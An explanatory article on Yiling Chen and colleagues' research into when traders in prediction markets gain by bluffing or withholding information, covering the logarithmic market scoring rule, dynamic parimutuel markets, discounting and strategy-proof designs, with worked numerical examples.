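# Yiling Chen on bluffing and withholding information in prediction markets

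## The market maker, and why a trader who trades once reports honestly

A prediction market is a market set up to produce a forecast. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if some event happens and nothing otherwise, and observers read the price as the probability of the event. A company that wants to know whether a product will launch on time can let its developers, managers and assistants trade such a contract, since each of them may know something the others do not. The forecast is only as good as the information traders put into the price. But a trader with valuable information may make more money by waiting to bet on it, or by betting the wrong way first, letting other people follow, and then taking the other side.

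The computer scientist Yiling Chen took up this question at Yahoo! Research. According to Penn State, Chen was a postdoctoral researcher there from 2006 to 2008 before joining the Harvard faculty. The core of the work is in two papers, a 2007 conference paper by Chen, Reeves and colleagues, *Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets*, and a longer 2009 journal article by Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, *Gaming Prediction Markets*. The economist Robin Hanson, who devised the market maker that both papers focus on, is a coauthor of each.

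### Why the market needs a subsidy

Most prediction markets work like a stock exchange. The operator matches buyers with sellers and takes no risk, so whatever one trader wins another loses. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that private information alone gives rational people no reason to trade in such a market. Their theorem assumes that traders are not risk-loving, agree on how to interpret new evidence, and have already made every trade worth making for other reasons, such as insurance, before they receive private news. If it is then common knowledge that everyone accepts a proposed trade (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on), nobody strictly gains from it. If all the traders are strictly risk-averse, no trade happens.

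Milgrom and Stokey give an example with two traders; call them Alice and Bob. An event has two possible outcomes, and the world is in one of five conditions, with these joint probabilities:

| Condition | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Alice learns only whether the condition is "1 or 2", "3 or 4", or 5. Bob learns only whether it is 1, "2 or 3", or "4 or 5". Under the proposed bet, Bob pays Alice a dollar on outcome 1 and Alice pays Bob a dollar on outcome 2. If the condition is 3, Alice sees "3 or 4", gives outcome 1 a probability of two thirds, and likes the bet. Bob sees "2 or 3", gives outcome 2 a probability of two thirds, and likes it too.

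But Bob would refuse in condition 1, where outcome 1 is 80% likely. So if Alice ever sees "1 or 2" and Bob accepts, the condition must be 2, where she loses three times in four. She should therefore refuse whenever she sees "1 or 2", and obviously also in condition 5. Bob, by the same reasoning, should refuse whenever he sees "4 or 5". That leaves Bob accepting only on "2 or 3", and Alice can work this out. Combined with her own "3 or 4", his acceptance tells her that the condition is 3, where the two outcomes are equally likely. A bet that looked like a two-to-one favourite to both sides is a coin toss, and the slightest risk aversion is enough to kill it. (The economist Milton Harris called the result the Groucho Marx Theorem, after the comedian's refusal to join any club that would accept him.)

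People do trade in real markets, and the usual explanation is that some of them are "noise traders", who trade for reasons other than information and whose losses make trading worthwhile for informed traders. But the presence of noise traders doesn't make informed traders honest. As Chen and colleagues point out, a trader who alone holds some information does better in such a market by leaking it into the price gradually.

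### Hanson's market scoring rule

The operator can instead pay for the information openly. Hanson's *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007) starts from scoring rules, which are formulas for paying a single forecaster according to the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster maximizes her expected payment by reporting her real belief. One example is the logarithmic rule, under which a forecaster who gave outcome i probability rᵢ receives a score of b log rᵢ if i occurs. The positive number b sets the size of the stakes.

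Hanson's idea was to let many people use one scoring rule in turn. The market opens with some forecast. Anyone may replace the current forecast at any time, provided they pay the score of the old forecast and collect the score of the new one. Under the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), a trader who moves the probability of outcome i from rᵢ to r′ᵢ therefore receives

b log r′ᵢ − b log rᵢ = b log(r′ᵢ / rᵢ)

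if outcome i occurs. The amount is negative if the trader lowered the probability of what then happened.

Adding up these payments over all the traders cancels every intermediate forecast, since one trader collects its score and the next trader pays it. The operator's total payment therefore depends only on the opening and final forecasts. The operator loses the most when traders end up certain of the right answer. If the market opens with n outcomes at equal probabilities, that maximum loss is b log n, which for two outcomes and b = 1 is 0.693 in natural logarithms. Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, specify that the b log n figure applies to a uniform opening price. By their general formula, however, a market that opens at 0.9 against 0.1 can cost its operator 2.303 if the unlikely outcome occurs.

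The traders as a group gain what the operator loses, so the no-trade argument no longer applies. Even a lone trader has a reason to take part.

In practice, users of an LMSR need not see scores. The operator can instead sell $1 contracts at a price that rises as people buy, and Chen and Pennock give the formulas that make this equivalent to the scoring version. With b = 1, a trader who moves the price from 0.5 to 0.8 buys 1.386 contracts for a total of $0.916. The trader makes $0.470 if the event happens and loses $0.916 if it does not, the same as in the scoring version (log 1.6 and log 0.4). By 2010, they write, the LMSR had become the de facto standard, with Yahoo!, Microsoft, Inkling Markets and Consensus Point among its users.

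### One trade, then two in a row

Suppose a trader believes that the event has probability 0.8 and finds the price at 0.5. The papers do not print this example, but the numbers follow from the LMSR formula with b = 1. If she moves the price to 0.8, her expected profit is

0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) = 0.193.

If she overstates her belief and moves the price to 0.9, she wins more when she is right but loses much more when she is wrong, and her expected profit falls to 0.148. Understating her belief also lowers her expected profit, to 0.167 if she moves the price to 0.7.

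In general, a trader with belief p who moves the price from q to p expects to earn b D(p||q), where

D(p||q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

is the relative entropy, a standard measure from information theory of how far the forecast q lies from p. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. So a trader who disagrees with the price always expects to gain by correcting it, and gains most by correcting it all the way. It follows that a trader's last move in an LMSR is always honest, whatever she did before, because from that point on she is just a forecaster facing a proper scoring rule. Economists call a mechanism with this property *myopically* incentive compatible: honesty is the best policy for anyone who ignores the effect of a trade on her own later trades.

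If nobody trades in between, two consecutive moves by the same trader always pay the same total as one move from start to finish. Suppose the trader with a belief of 0.8 first pushes the price the wrong way, from 0.5 down to 0.3. She expects to lose 0.341 on that move. She then moves the price from 0.3 up to 0.8 and expects to make 0.534. Her expected total is 0.193, the same as for going directly from 0.5 to 0.8, because the score of the forecast 0.3 is added in the first move and subtracted in the second.

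Now suppose Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again. The profits from the three trades still add up to the profit of a single move from the opening price to the final one, so Alice earns that total minus Bob's profit. If the final price reflects everything the two of them know, the total is fixed, and Alice can earn more only by leaving less for Bob. Much of the later analysis is about which first move by Alice leaves Bob with the least.

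### The model

This sequence, Alice then Bob then Alice, is the smallest market in which a trader can profit by misleading another, and Chen and colleagues made it their basic case in 2007. The event has two possible outcomes, Y and N. The traders start from the same prior probability, and each receives a private signal. They all know the information structure, which is the joint probability distribution of the outcome and all the signals, but not which signals the others received. They are risk-neutral, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, see all earlier prices, and move one at a time in an order they know in advance.

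Truthful betting means moving the price to one's real belief at the first opportunity. Bluffing means betting against one's own information to mislead later traders and profit from their mistakes. Strategic reticence means withholding information by waiting, staying out altogether, or moving the price only part of the way to one's belief.

Whether bluffing or withholding information is profitable depends on how the traders' signals relate to one another. Chen and colleagues consider two cases in their 2009 article.

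Signals are *conditionally independent* if they are independent of one another once the outcome is given. Chen and colleagues give the example of a batch of products made from either good or poor materials. An item made from good materials has a 1% chance of breaking in its first month, and one made from poor materials has a 10% chance. Each customer sees only whether their own item broke. The quality of the materials is already fixed, and each customer has a separate noisy test of it. Such signals are not independent in the ordinary sense. If good and poor materials are equally likely at first (an assumption added here for the arithmetic), any one item has a 5.5% chance of breaking. After one customer's item breaks, the chance that another's will break rises to 9.2%, because poor materials now look likelier. Chen and colleagues prove that conditionally independent signals are never independent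 in the ordinary sense if they carry any information about the outcome.

Signals are called *independent* if they are statistically independent before anyone knows the outcome and together help determine it. The example here is an election in which each trader's private information is their own vote. Knowing one vote arguably doesn't help predict another, but together the votes decide the winner. The votes become related once the result is known. If candidate A wins among three voters and one of them voted for B, the other two must have voted for A.

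Informative signals cannot satisfy both definitions, but they can easily satisfy neither. Real traders' signals probably satisfy neither, because traders read the same newspapers but also have their own sources. Several of the proofs for independent signals also require that a trader's signal always changes the forecast, whatever the others' signals are. The election example meets this condition if the traders are a few voters in a large electorate, but not if three traders are the whole electorate, because two votes for A decide the election and the third vote then makes no difference to the forecast.

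The papers model rational traders using perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a set of strategies and beliefs in which every trader's play is optimal at every point given those beliefs, and the beliefs follow from Bayes' rule wherever it applies. The *weak* version doesn't restrict what traders believe after a move that should never happen in equilibrium, so it admits more equilibria. Chen and colleagues use the stricter version to exhibit a particular equilibrium and the weak one to prove that no honest equilibrium exists, which makes each result as strong as possible. They also note that any equilibrium with bluffing must involve randomising. If Alice lied predictably, Bob would work out her information from her trades.

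### An early case where honesty loses

In June 2007, Nikolova and Sami's *A Strategic Model for Information Markets* had already described a market in which honest trading is not optimal, and the 2009 article credits them for it. Alice trades first and last, with Bob in between, and each has a signal of 0 or 1. Alice's two signals are equally likely, while Bob gets a 0 with probability 0.55. The event has probability 0.3 if both see 0, 0.9 if Alice sees 0 and Bob sees 1, 0.7 if Alice sees 1 and Bob sees 0, and 0.1 if both see 1. A 1 from Bob therefore makes the event more likely if Alice has a 0 and less likely if she has a 1.

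Nikolova and Sami analysed this in a geometric betting game, in which prices are points on a circle, and remarked that the problem could also arise in market scoring rules, perhaps with different numbers. Their original numbers also produce it in the LMSR. Suppose Alice sees a 0. Her honest forecast is 0.57, and moving the price there from the prior of 0.5 earns her an expected 0.0098 (again with b = 1). Bob then infers her signal and moves the price to the correct value, so she has nothing to gain by trading again. Suppose instead she moves the price to 0.43, as if she had seen a 1. She expects to lose 0.030 on this trade. But Bob believes she saw a 1, so he interprets his own signal backwards. He moves the price to 0.7 when it should be 0.3, or to 0.1 when it should be 0.9, and Alice earns an expected 0.977 by correcting it. Overall, she expects to gain about 0.948, while Bob expects to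 lose 0.737 instead of making the 0.201 he would have made in the honest market.

The calculation assumes that Bob trusts Alice. It shows that honest trading is not an equilibrium here, but not that Alice could make 0.948 if Bob expected the trick. Nikolova and Sami point to an equilibrium of their game in which neither trader moves until Alice's last turn, when she trades on her own signal. Bob's silence is reasonable because, without a hint from Alice, the event has probability 0.5 whichever signal he has. The market then closes at a probability of 0.57 or 0.43, although the two traders' combined information would put it at 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9.

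They suggested shrinking the stakes with every move so that Alice would rather take her profit early, but they did not analyse how well this would work. They also left open the general question of which markets allow this kind of manipulation.

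## 2007: a proof of honest trading, a bluff and a case for silence

In a 2007 paper, Chen and colleagues answered part of the question that Nikolova and Sami had left open. Stanko Dimitrov and Rahul Sami were working on the same question independently at the time. Chen's group proved that honest trading is an equilibrium in the LMSR when the traders' signals are conditionally independent, and found an equilibrium with bluffing when the signals are related in another way. They also showed that a trader may prefer to keep quiet under a different market maker.

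### Why Alice wants to go first

The proof of honest trading starts from a simpler game in which Alice and Bob each trade only once, so both trade honestly. Alice chooses who goes first after seeing her signal, and she only has to work out whether going first or second pays more.

Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely, the price opens at 0.5, and each trader has a signal that is right 80% of the time. (The paper has no numerical example; these figures follow from its formulas.) Alice's signal points to Y. If she goes first, she moves the price to 0.8 and expects to make 0.193, as in the earlier example. If Bob goes first, there is a 68% chance that his signal agrees with hers. In that case he moves the price to 0.8, and she moves it to 0.941 and expects to make 0.081. There is a 32% chance that his signal disagrees with hers. In that case he moves the price to 0.2, and she moves it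 back to 0.5 and expects to make 0.223. On average she makes 0.126 by going second, which is 0.066 less than by going first. She makes more by going first because the two signals overlap, and the first trader collects the profit on the information they have in common.

In general, write a for Alice's signal, b for Bob's and z for the outcome. If the market opens at the prior probability, Alice earns log[Pr(z|a)/Pr(z)] by going first and log[Pr(z|a,b)/Pr(z|b)] by going second. Because the signals are conditionally independent, Bayes' rule gives

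Pr(z|a,b) / Pr(z|a) = Pr(b|z) / Pr(b|a) and Pr(z|b) / Pr(z) = Pr(b|z) / Pr(b).

When we subtract Alice's second profit from her first, Pr(b|z) cancels and the difference is log[Pr(b|a)/Pr(b)]. The outcome has dropped out altogether. Averaged over the signals Bob might have, given Alice's, the advantage of going first is

Σ Pr(b|a) log[Pr(b|a) / Pr(b)],

which is the relative entropy between what Alice expects Bob to have seen and what an outsider would expect. So it is never negative, and it is positive whenever Alice's signal helps her predict Bob's, as informative signals that are conditionally independent always do. In the example, Alice's signal raises the chance that Bob's points to Y from 50% to 68%, and the relative entropy is 0.066, as it should be.

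The next step relies on the argument also holding for markets that open at a price other than the prior. In such markets, Chen and colleagues let Bob treat the opening price as if it were Alice's honest forecast. If the price is more extreme than any forecast she could honestly make, he assumes she has her most extreme signal. Alice still does at least as well by going first.

### From one trade each to any finite market

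Now suppose Alice trades both before and after Bob, and she considers a dishonest first move to some price r. Two consecutive moves pay the same total as one, so honest trading is worth the same to her as moving to r and then to her honest forecast before Bob trades. In the dishonest plan, she moves to r, lets Bob trade, and then corrects the price. Both plans start with the move to r, so she is choosing whether to go first or second in a market that opens at r, and she already knows that going first is at least as good.

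With the 80% signals, suppose Alice sees Y and bluffs by moving the price from 0.5 to 0.2. She expects to lose 0.639 on that trade. Bob believes her, and she expects to make 0.560 by correcting the price after he trades, for a net loss of 0.079. She would expect to make 0.126 by waiting for Bob to trade and 0.193 by trading honestly. The bluff misleads Bob, but he has his own informative signal about the same fact, so his error is too small for Alice to recover her loss.

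Backward induction extends this result to any finite number of traders and trades. A trader's last move is always honest. Everyone who trades between her last two moves can be treated as a single Bob who holds all their signals. Together, those signals are still conditionally independent of hers, so the three-trade result applies and she is also honest at her second-to-last move. Repeating this step shows that she is honest at every earlier move, back to her first.

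This shows that honest trading is an equilibrium, but it doesn't rule out others in which people bluff. In the 2009 article, Chen and colleagues ruled them out, provided that every signal carries some information and no two signals lead a trader to the same belief. Alice's last trade puts everything that she and Bob know into the price, so she does best by leaving Bob as little profit as possible. Bob's expected profit is the uncertainty about his signal given Alice's price, minus the uncertainty about it given the outcome. Alice can't affect the second quantity, and she minimizes the first by revealing everything she knows. In any supposed equilibrium with bluffing, she could therefore do better by trading honestly.

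### The coin-flip bluff

The 2007 paper gives a small example with signals that are not conditionally independent. Alice and Bob each see the toss of their own coin, and they trade on whether both coins came up heads. The tosses are independent, like the votes in the election example. Since Alice can't infer anything about Bob's toss from her own, she no longer has the advantage from going first that kept her honest before.

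With fair coins and an opening price of 1/4, an honest Alice moves the price to 1/2 if she has heads and to 0 if she has tails. Suppose Bob trusts her, but she has tails and moves the price to 1/2 anyway. She knows the event cannot happen, so this trade will lose her 0.405. But if Bob has heads, he concludes that both coins are heads and moves the price to 1. Alice then moves it to 0. When the event fails, the LMSR pays log[1/(1 − q)] for lowering the price from q to 0, which grows without limit as q approaches 1. The money comes from Bob, because the operator's loss is capped. So Bob cannot trust her completely, and honest trading is not an equilibrium.

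Chen and colleagues then looked for an equilibrium in which Alice sometimes bluffs. They simplified the game by restricting her first move to either trading honestly or trading as if she had heads. These are the same if she has heads, so the only unknown is f, the probability that she fakes heads when she has tails.

If Bob has tails, he moves the price to 0. If he has heads and sees a price of 1/2, the probability that Alice really has heads too is x = 1/(1 + f), and he moves the price there. For Alice to fake some of the time and not always or never, the two moves must be worth the same to her when she has tails. Faking puts her log 2, or 0.693, behind honesty after the first trade. Half the time Bob has tails as well, and he corrects the price himself and leaves her nothing. The other half, he moves it to x and she makes log[1/(1 − x)] by moving it to 0. She breaks even if

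½ log[1/(1 − x)] = log 2,

which gives x = 3/4 and therefore f = 1/3. Alice fakes heads one time in three when she has tails, and Bob goes only to 3/4 when he has heads.

If heads has probability p instead of 1/2, Bob moves to x = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/p), and Alice fakes with probability f = p(1 − x)/[(1 − p)x]. Neither depends on the opening price. Alice fakes about 6% of the time when p is 10%, and about 76% of the time when p is 90%. She has to fake less often when heads is rare, because otherwise Bob would stop believing her.

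With fair coins, Alice expects to make 0.288, against 0.216 if both traded honestly, while Bob's expected profit falls from 0.347 to 0.275. Alice's gain comes entirely from the cases where she really has heads. Bob has to allow for a bluff, so when both coins are heads he stops at 3/4, and Alice collects another log(4/3) by moving the price to 1. When she has tails, she expects 0.288 whether she bluffs or not, the same as in an honest market. The market still ends at the right answer, since Alice's last trade takes the price to 0 or 1, but the price can mislead anyone who reads it before then.

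The restriction to two first moves is serious, because a real trader could also leave the price alone or move it to 0.4, and the proof doesn't consider what Alice would gain by doing so. The 2009 article presents the result more cautiously, as a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium of a restricted game. Later work, discussed in the next section, lets Alice choose any price. The proof that full honesty fails doesn't depend on the restriction.

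Dependent signals don't always lead to bluffing either. In another example from Chen and colleagues, the market is on the same question, but Alice sees one of the coins, and Bob has a 50% chance of seeing that same coin and otherwise sees nothing. Here Alice should reveal her information immediately. Bob never knows anything that she doesn't, so waiting only gives him a chance to take her profit. She would also do worse by bluffing. If she has tails and fakes heads, she loses 0.405 at once and has only an even chance of winning back 0.693, whereas trading honestly would earn her a certain 0.288. Chen and colleagues note that in the extreme case where all the traders have the same information, the market is simply a race to trade on it first.

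### Keeping quiet in a dynamic parimutuel market

The LMSR sells contracts that pay a fixed $1 if their outcome occurs, so later trades can't change what a winning contract is worth. In ordinary parimutuel betting, as at a racetrack, later bets do change the payout, because all the money goes into a pool that the winning bettors share. If people bet $800 on A and $200 on B, and A wins, each dollar bet on A gets back $1.25, no matter when it was bet. Nobody has a reason to bet early, and people with information do best to wait until the last minute. In *A Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Market for Hedging, Wagering, and Information Aggregation*, Pennock (2004) proposed selling shares of the pool at a price that rises as people buy. Those who back an outcome before it is popular get more shares for their money. But no one knows what a share will pay until the market closes, because later purchases change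 both the size of the pool and the number of shares that divide it.

Yahoo! and O'Reilly Media tried out a dynamic pari-mutuel market in the Tech Buzz Game, a play-money game that opened in March 2005, in which people bet on how often others would search for rival technologies. Chen, Pennock and Kasturi report in *An Empirical Study of Dynamic Pari-mutuel Markets* that the game began with a formula that kept the ratio of two technologies' prices equal to the ratio of the money bet on them. In the second week, players found a way to make riskless profits, and prices in some markets fell towards zero. The operators paused the game and reopened it on 1 April with the formula that the 2007 paper analyses, which is based on the ratio of shares.

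With q_Y shares outstanding on Y and q_N on N, and the formula's scale factor set to 1, the price of a Y share is

q_Y / √(q_Y² + q_N²).

If Y occurs, each Y share pays 1 divided by its closing price, so it pays at least $1. The market's probability for Y is the square of the price, because a share that costs c and pays 1/c breaks even if Y has probability c². A market that opens with one share on each side has prices of 0.707 and a probability of 1/2.

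Now suppose that Alice gives Y a probability p above 1/2, trades only once, and expects someone who knows the outcome to trade after her. If Y is true, her successor will buy Y shares without limit and drive the payoff per share down to $1. If Y is false, her shares pay nothing. A Y share is therefore worth p to her, and she buys only until its price reaches p, at which point the market's probability is p². If p is below 0.707, the shares already cost more than they are worth to her, so she doesn't trade and the market's probability stays at 1/2.

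At p = 0.8 that is 0.64. By the paper's formulas, she buys a third of a share for 25.2 cents and expects to get 26.7 cents back. A trader who thinks Y is 70% likely doesn't trade at all, and the market stays at 50%. This is strategic reticence by someone who trades only once, which cannot happen in the LMSR. Chen and colleagues chose a perfectly informed successor to represent a market that stays open after the outcome is known, so the situation is less unusual than it sounds.

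They compare this with a trader who trades alone and who, they say, would move the market's probability to p. That seems to be a mistake. With a successor who buys nothing, their own profit formula gives a best stopping point of about 0.72 when p = 0.8, because each extra share Alice buys lowers the payoff on those she already holds. But she would still trade at any p above 1/2, so the silence below 0.707 is due to the successor.

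Two years later, Lin and Chen, in *Gaming Dynamic Parimutuel Markets*, replaced the perfectly informed successor with an ordinary one. Alice and Bob have conditionally independent signals that are right with probabilities θ_A and θ_B, and the two outcomes are equally likely at first. Bob's trade sets the final payoff, so Alice averages over what he might do to find the expected payoff of a share, and buys until the price reaches it. If the market opens at even odds, that expected payoff is

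√[θ_A θ_B (θ_A θ_B + (1 − θ_A)(1 − θ_B))] + √[θ_A (1 − θ_B)(θ_A (1 − θ_B) + (1 − θ_A) θ_B)].

When θ_B = 1, the formula reduces to θ_A, which is the 2007 result. Other values of θ_B show how extreme that case was. The figures in this table come from the formula and assume that Alice's signal is right 80% of the time.

| How often Bob's signal is right | Market probability after Alice's trade |
|---|---|
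| 80% | 0.785 |
| 90% | 0.764 |
| 99% | 0.695 |
| 100% | 0.640 |

So Alice holds back very little unless Bob is close to infallible. A trader with a weaker signal withholds it more readily. If Alice is right 60% of the time and Bob 95%, she stays out, and the final price reflects only Bob's signal.

Lin and Chen call Alice's play truthful if she either buys according to her real signal or stays out, although some of this play is strategic reticence under the 2007 definition. In their sense, truthful play is an equilibrium when the market opens at even odds and each trader has one turn. To pretend to have the opposite signal, Alice would have to buy the opposite shares, which cost more than she expects them to pay.

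At other opening prices, Alice may gain by misleading Bob even though she never trades again. Suppose Y shares open at 1/3, which is cheap enough that she buys them whichever signal she has, but she buys more if her signal favours Y. When it does favour Y, she can mislead Bob by buying the smaller amount. Bob then thinks Y less likely than he should and leaves its final price lower, which raises the payoff per share. In a case close to Lin and Chen's own, with both signals right 60% of the time, their formulas give Alice an expected profit of 0.573 from misleading Bob and 0.430 from playing truthfully, for each Y share outstanding at the start. When she misleads him, she buys about half as many shares but expects each to pay 0.94 instead of 0.77. The example needs a badly mispriced opening, since a price of 1/3 means a market probability of 1/9 for an event that everyone initially considers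 an even bet.

Bluffing becomes easier if Alice also gets a turn after Bob. Lin and Chen found that if Alice is right 60% of the time and Bob, who trusts her, is right 80% of the time, she does better by first buying the wrong shares, even when the opening odds are equal. In a market that opens with one share on each side, by their formulas she would expect to make about 0.013 by bluffing and about 0.0025 by being truthful. The signals here are conditionally independent, so in an LMSR with the same traders, honest trading would be the only equilibrium.

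## 2008 to 2013: independent information, a discount on late trades, and delay instead of bluffing

While Chen's group was proving that honest trading is an equilibrium in one kind of market, Dimitrov and Sami, at the University of Michigan, were studying another. They presented a first version of their work at a workshop in 2007 and the full paper at a conference in July 2008. *Non-myopic strategies in prediction markets* (Dimitrov and Sami, 2008) proved that when two partly informed traders use an LMSR, honest trading is an equilibrium only in special cases. "It could happen quite widely that bluffing is profitable," Sami said in The University Record's *Bluffing could be common in prediction markets, study shows*.

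The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of information. Wellman, Hong and Page explain the difference by cause and effect in *The Structure of Signals* (2012). The quality of the materials in a batch of products affects which items break, so the outcome causes the signals, which are conditionally independent. In an election, the signals are votes, which are independent and cause the outcome. The two groups merged their projects in the 2009 article, which covers both cases with one argument.

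### Leaving Bob as little as possible

In the Alice-Bob-Alice game, the two traders' expected profits add up to a fixed total, so Alice's best first move is the one that minimizes Bob's expected profit. In equilibrium Bob knows her strategy but not her signal, and Chen and colleagues ask what he would earn against each possible strategy.

Alice leaves Bob too much profit if he can improve the price without using his own signal. Suppose her strategy takes the price to 0.6 in situations where the event happens only half the time. Bob's trade can be split into two moves, one from 0.6 to 0.5 and one from 0.5 to his own belief. The move to 0.5 earns him an expected 0.020, and he needs no private information to make it. Alice would have done better to stop at 0.5 herself. So under her best strategy, the price she leaves always equals the probability of the event, given her strategy and her choice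 of that price. This is the *consistency condition*.

Many strategies satisfy this condition, including honesty and silence. When the traders' signals are conditionally independent, honesty leaves Bob the least profit, so it is the only equilibrium. Chen and colleagues extend this result to markets with no fixed last trade, where honest trading is the only equilibrium that reveals all the traders' information in a finite number of trades.

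When the signals are independent, Bob expects the least profit if Alice stays silent before he trades. Suppose a product will launch on time with probability 0.9 if its design and factory are both ready, 0.2 if only one is, and 0.1 if neither is. Each is ready with probability 1/2, independently of the other. Alice knows whether the design is ready, and Bob knows whether the factory is. This example is not in the papers, but the figures follow from their formulas. The market opens at the prior probability, 0.35.

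If Alice is honest, she moves the price to 0.55 or 0.15. Bob then expects to make 0.275 if the price is 0.55 and 0.010 if it is 0.15, which averages 0.143. If she leaves the price at 0.35, he expects to make only 0.092. Their combined expected profit is 0.235 either way, so Alice raises her own from 0.092 to 0.143 by staying silent. Bob profits more from news about the factory when he already knows that the design is ready, and Alice earns very little by revealing this to him through an honest trade.

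The general proof works by merging prices. If Alice's first move can end at two or more different prices, she can lower Bob's expected profit by sometimes moving to a price halfway between two of them instead, because relative entropy is convex. Repeating this step leaves a single price that she chooses whatever her signal is. Bob learns nothing from that price, so by the consistency condition it must be the prior. If the market opened at the prior, Alice doesn't trade.

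### What a bluff is worth

Chen and colleagues proved that honest trading is not an equilibrium by working out what Alice gains if she bluffs while Bob expects honesty. They did not claim that traders with independent signals will stay silent. To prove that, they would have had to specify how Bob reacts to every price Alice might choose, and show that none of his reactions gives her a reason to trade.

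Write a for her real signal, ã for the signal she pretends to have, b for Bob's signal, and p(·) for the correct forecast given the signals in brackets. Her gain over honest trading is

Σ Pr(b|a) D(p(a,b) || p(ã,b)) − D(p(a) || p(ã)).

The sum is what she expects to make by correcting Bob's mistake. The last term is how much worse she does on her first trade than if she had been honest. If Alice knows that the design is not ready but trades as if it were, Bob moves the price to 0.9 when it should be 0.2, or to 0.2 when it should be 0.1. She expects to make 0.700 by correcting him but does 0.346 worse on her first trade than if she had been honest, so she expects to gain 0.354 overall.

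Convexity makes the gain positive here too. When the signals are independent, Alice's signal doesn't change the probabilities of Bob's signals, so averaging p(a,b) over his signals gives p(a), and averaging p(ã,b) gives p(ã). The average distance between pairs of forecasts is never less than the distance between their averages, so the sum is at least as large as the last term. The sum is strictly larger if a trader's signal always changes the forecast, whatever the other traders' signals are. The argument fails for conditionally independent signals, because Alice's real signal and the one she pretends to have imply different probabilities for Bob's.

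The result carries over to any finite market in which someone trades more than once, since everyone who trades between her last two turns can again be treated as a single Bob. If people can always come back for another trade, and their signals are independent and satisfy the same condition, then no equilibrium reveals everything in a finite number of trades. Suppose there were an equilibrium that always revealed everything by some particular trade. The person trading just before it would prefer to bluff, let the next trader act on the bluff, and then return to correct the price.

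### Shrinking the stakes

Nikolova and Sami had suggested making later trades count for less, so that traders would want to take their profits early. In the 2009 article, Chen and colleagues worked out the effect of this in an LMSR with two traders, Alice and Bob, who take turns. The operator multiplies the gains and losses from later trades by increasing powers of δ, a number between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues define the market with another factor of δ after every trade, but in their convergence proof they add one only after each pair of trades, one by Alice and one by Bob. The figures below follow the proof.

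The discount doesn't raise the operator's maximum loss, and honest trading remains the only equilibrium when signals are conditionally independent. But it doesn't make everyone honest when signals are independent. In the coin-flip market, a bluff against a trusting Bob can earn an unlimited amount, even if the discount reduces each profit to 90% of its value. Chen and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium the price still approaches the correct one, at a rate that depends on how strongly the signals complement each other.

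They measure this with a *complementarity coefficient*, which is the sum of the expected profits from trading on Alice's signal alone and on Bob's alone, divided by the expected profit from trading on both together. The signals are substitutes if the coefficient is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. By this formula, two conditionally independent signals that are each right 80% of the time, with even prior odds, have a coefficient of 1.21. The coefficient is 0.78 for the product launch and about 0.05 for Nikolova and Sami's market, where each signal is nearly worthless without the other.

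The coefficient can change as traders reveal information, so the bound uses the lowest value it reaches at any point in the equilibrium. Call this Ĉ. Let Dₙ be the expected relative entropy between the correct price, given both signals, and the market price after n trades. Then for independent signals and a market that opens at the prior,

Dₙ ≤ D₀ δ^(nk), where k = log(1 + Ĉ) / (4 log(1/Ĉ)).

The proof starts from the least each trader can expect to earn. Alice can secure the value of her own signal by trading honestly at once. Bob can expect at least the value of his, because no trade Alice makes first can leave him with less than he would earn if she stayed silent. Together, they must therefore earn a certain share of the total. The discount limits how much of that share they can earn late, so they must earn the rest early, which they can do only by moving the price closer to the truth.

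With δ = 0.9, the formula gives these limits after 100 trades:

| Lowest complementarity coefficient (Ĉ) | Largest possible share of the initial error remaining |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 21% |
| 0.25 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 90% |

The guarantee is weakest where bluffing and silence do the most damage. Even with Ĉ at its maximum of about 0.05 in Nikolova and Sami's market, the formula guarantees that 100 trades will remove at least 4% of the error. The error may fall much further in the actual equilibrium, since the formula gives only an upper bound on what remains. But Ĉ depends on how the traders play, so an operator can't calculate it in advance, and the proof doesn't show how low it can be.

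A lower δ speeds up convergence but has a drawback that the model leaves out. All the traders in the model have their information from the start, whereas in a real market people learn things along the way. After 100 trades at δ = 0.9, the stakes are down to about half a percent of their original size, so someone who hears important news then has little reason to trade on it.

### Paying every trader separately

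Ghoneim and Williamson (2012), in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, pursued the stricter goal of making honesty each trader's best policy whatever the other traders do. In an ordinary market scoring rule, a trader pays the score of the forecast just before hers, so she gains by waiting for a bad forecast or by causing one. Their design has each trader report two forecasts, a private forecast based only on her own information and another that also uses what she has learned from others. The operator pays her only for her last report and subtracts the score of whichever other trader's private forecast gives her the highest expected profit. She gains nothing by waiting for a better moment, and she can't mislead anyone into a worse private forecast, because in their model private forecasts don't respond to other people's trades.

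The drawback is that the traders' payments no longer cancel out as they do in the LMSR, so the operator's worst-case loss is multiplied by the number of traders. Under the logarithmic rule, the loss has no limit even for one trader, because somebody else's private forecast may have given almost no probability to the actual outcome. Ghoneim and Williamson acknowledge the unbounded loss but argue that it is the least an operator can pay for this kind of honesty.

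They also add a rule for traders who doubt that other people's opinions improve their own. Once the outcome is known, the operator pays a trader for whichever of her two forecasts earns more. This rule seems to be a mistake. If the only other private forecast is 0.5, a trader who knows nothing can report a probability of 1 in one forecast and 0 in the other, and collect 0.693 whatever happens. Removing the rule fixes this problem but not the unlimited loss.

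Later researchers have generally preferred the discount. Ostrovsky used the discounted market as one of the two trading models in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (2018) proposes three ways to make honesty optimal and concludes that only discounting has all the desirable properties.

### Everyone waits

The 2009 article left open how traders with independent signals would behave and whether their game has an equilibrium. In 2013, Gao, Zhang and Chen showed in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act* that, in markets with a finite number of trades, an equilibrium exists and the traders delay in every equilibrium.

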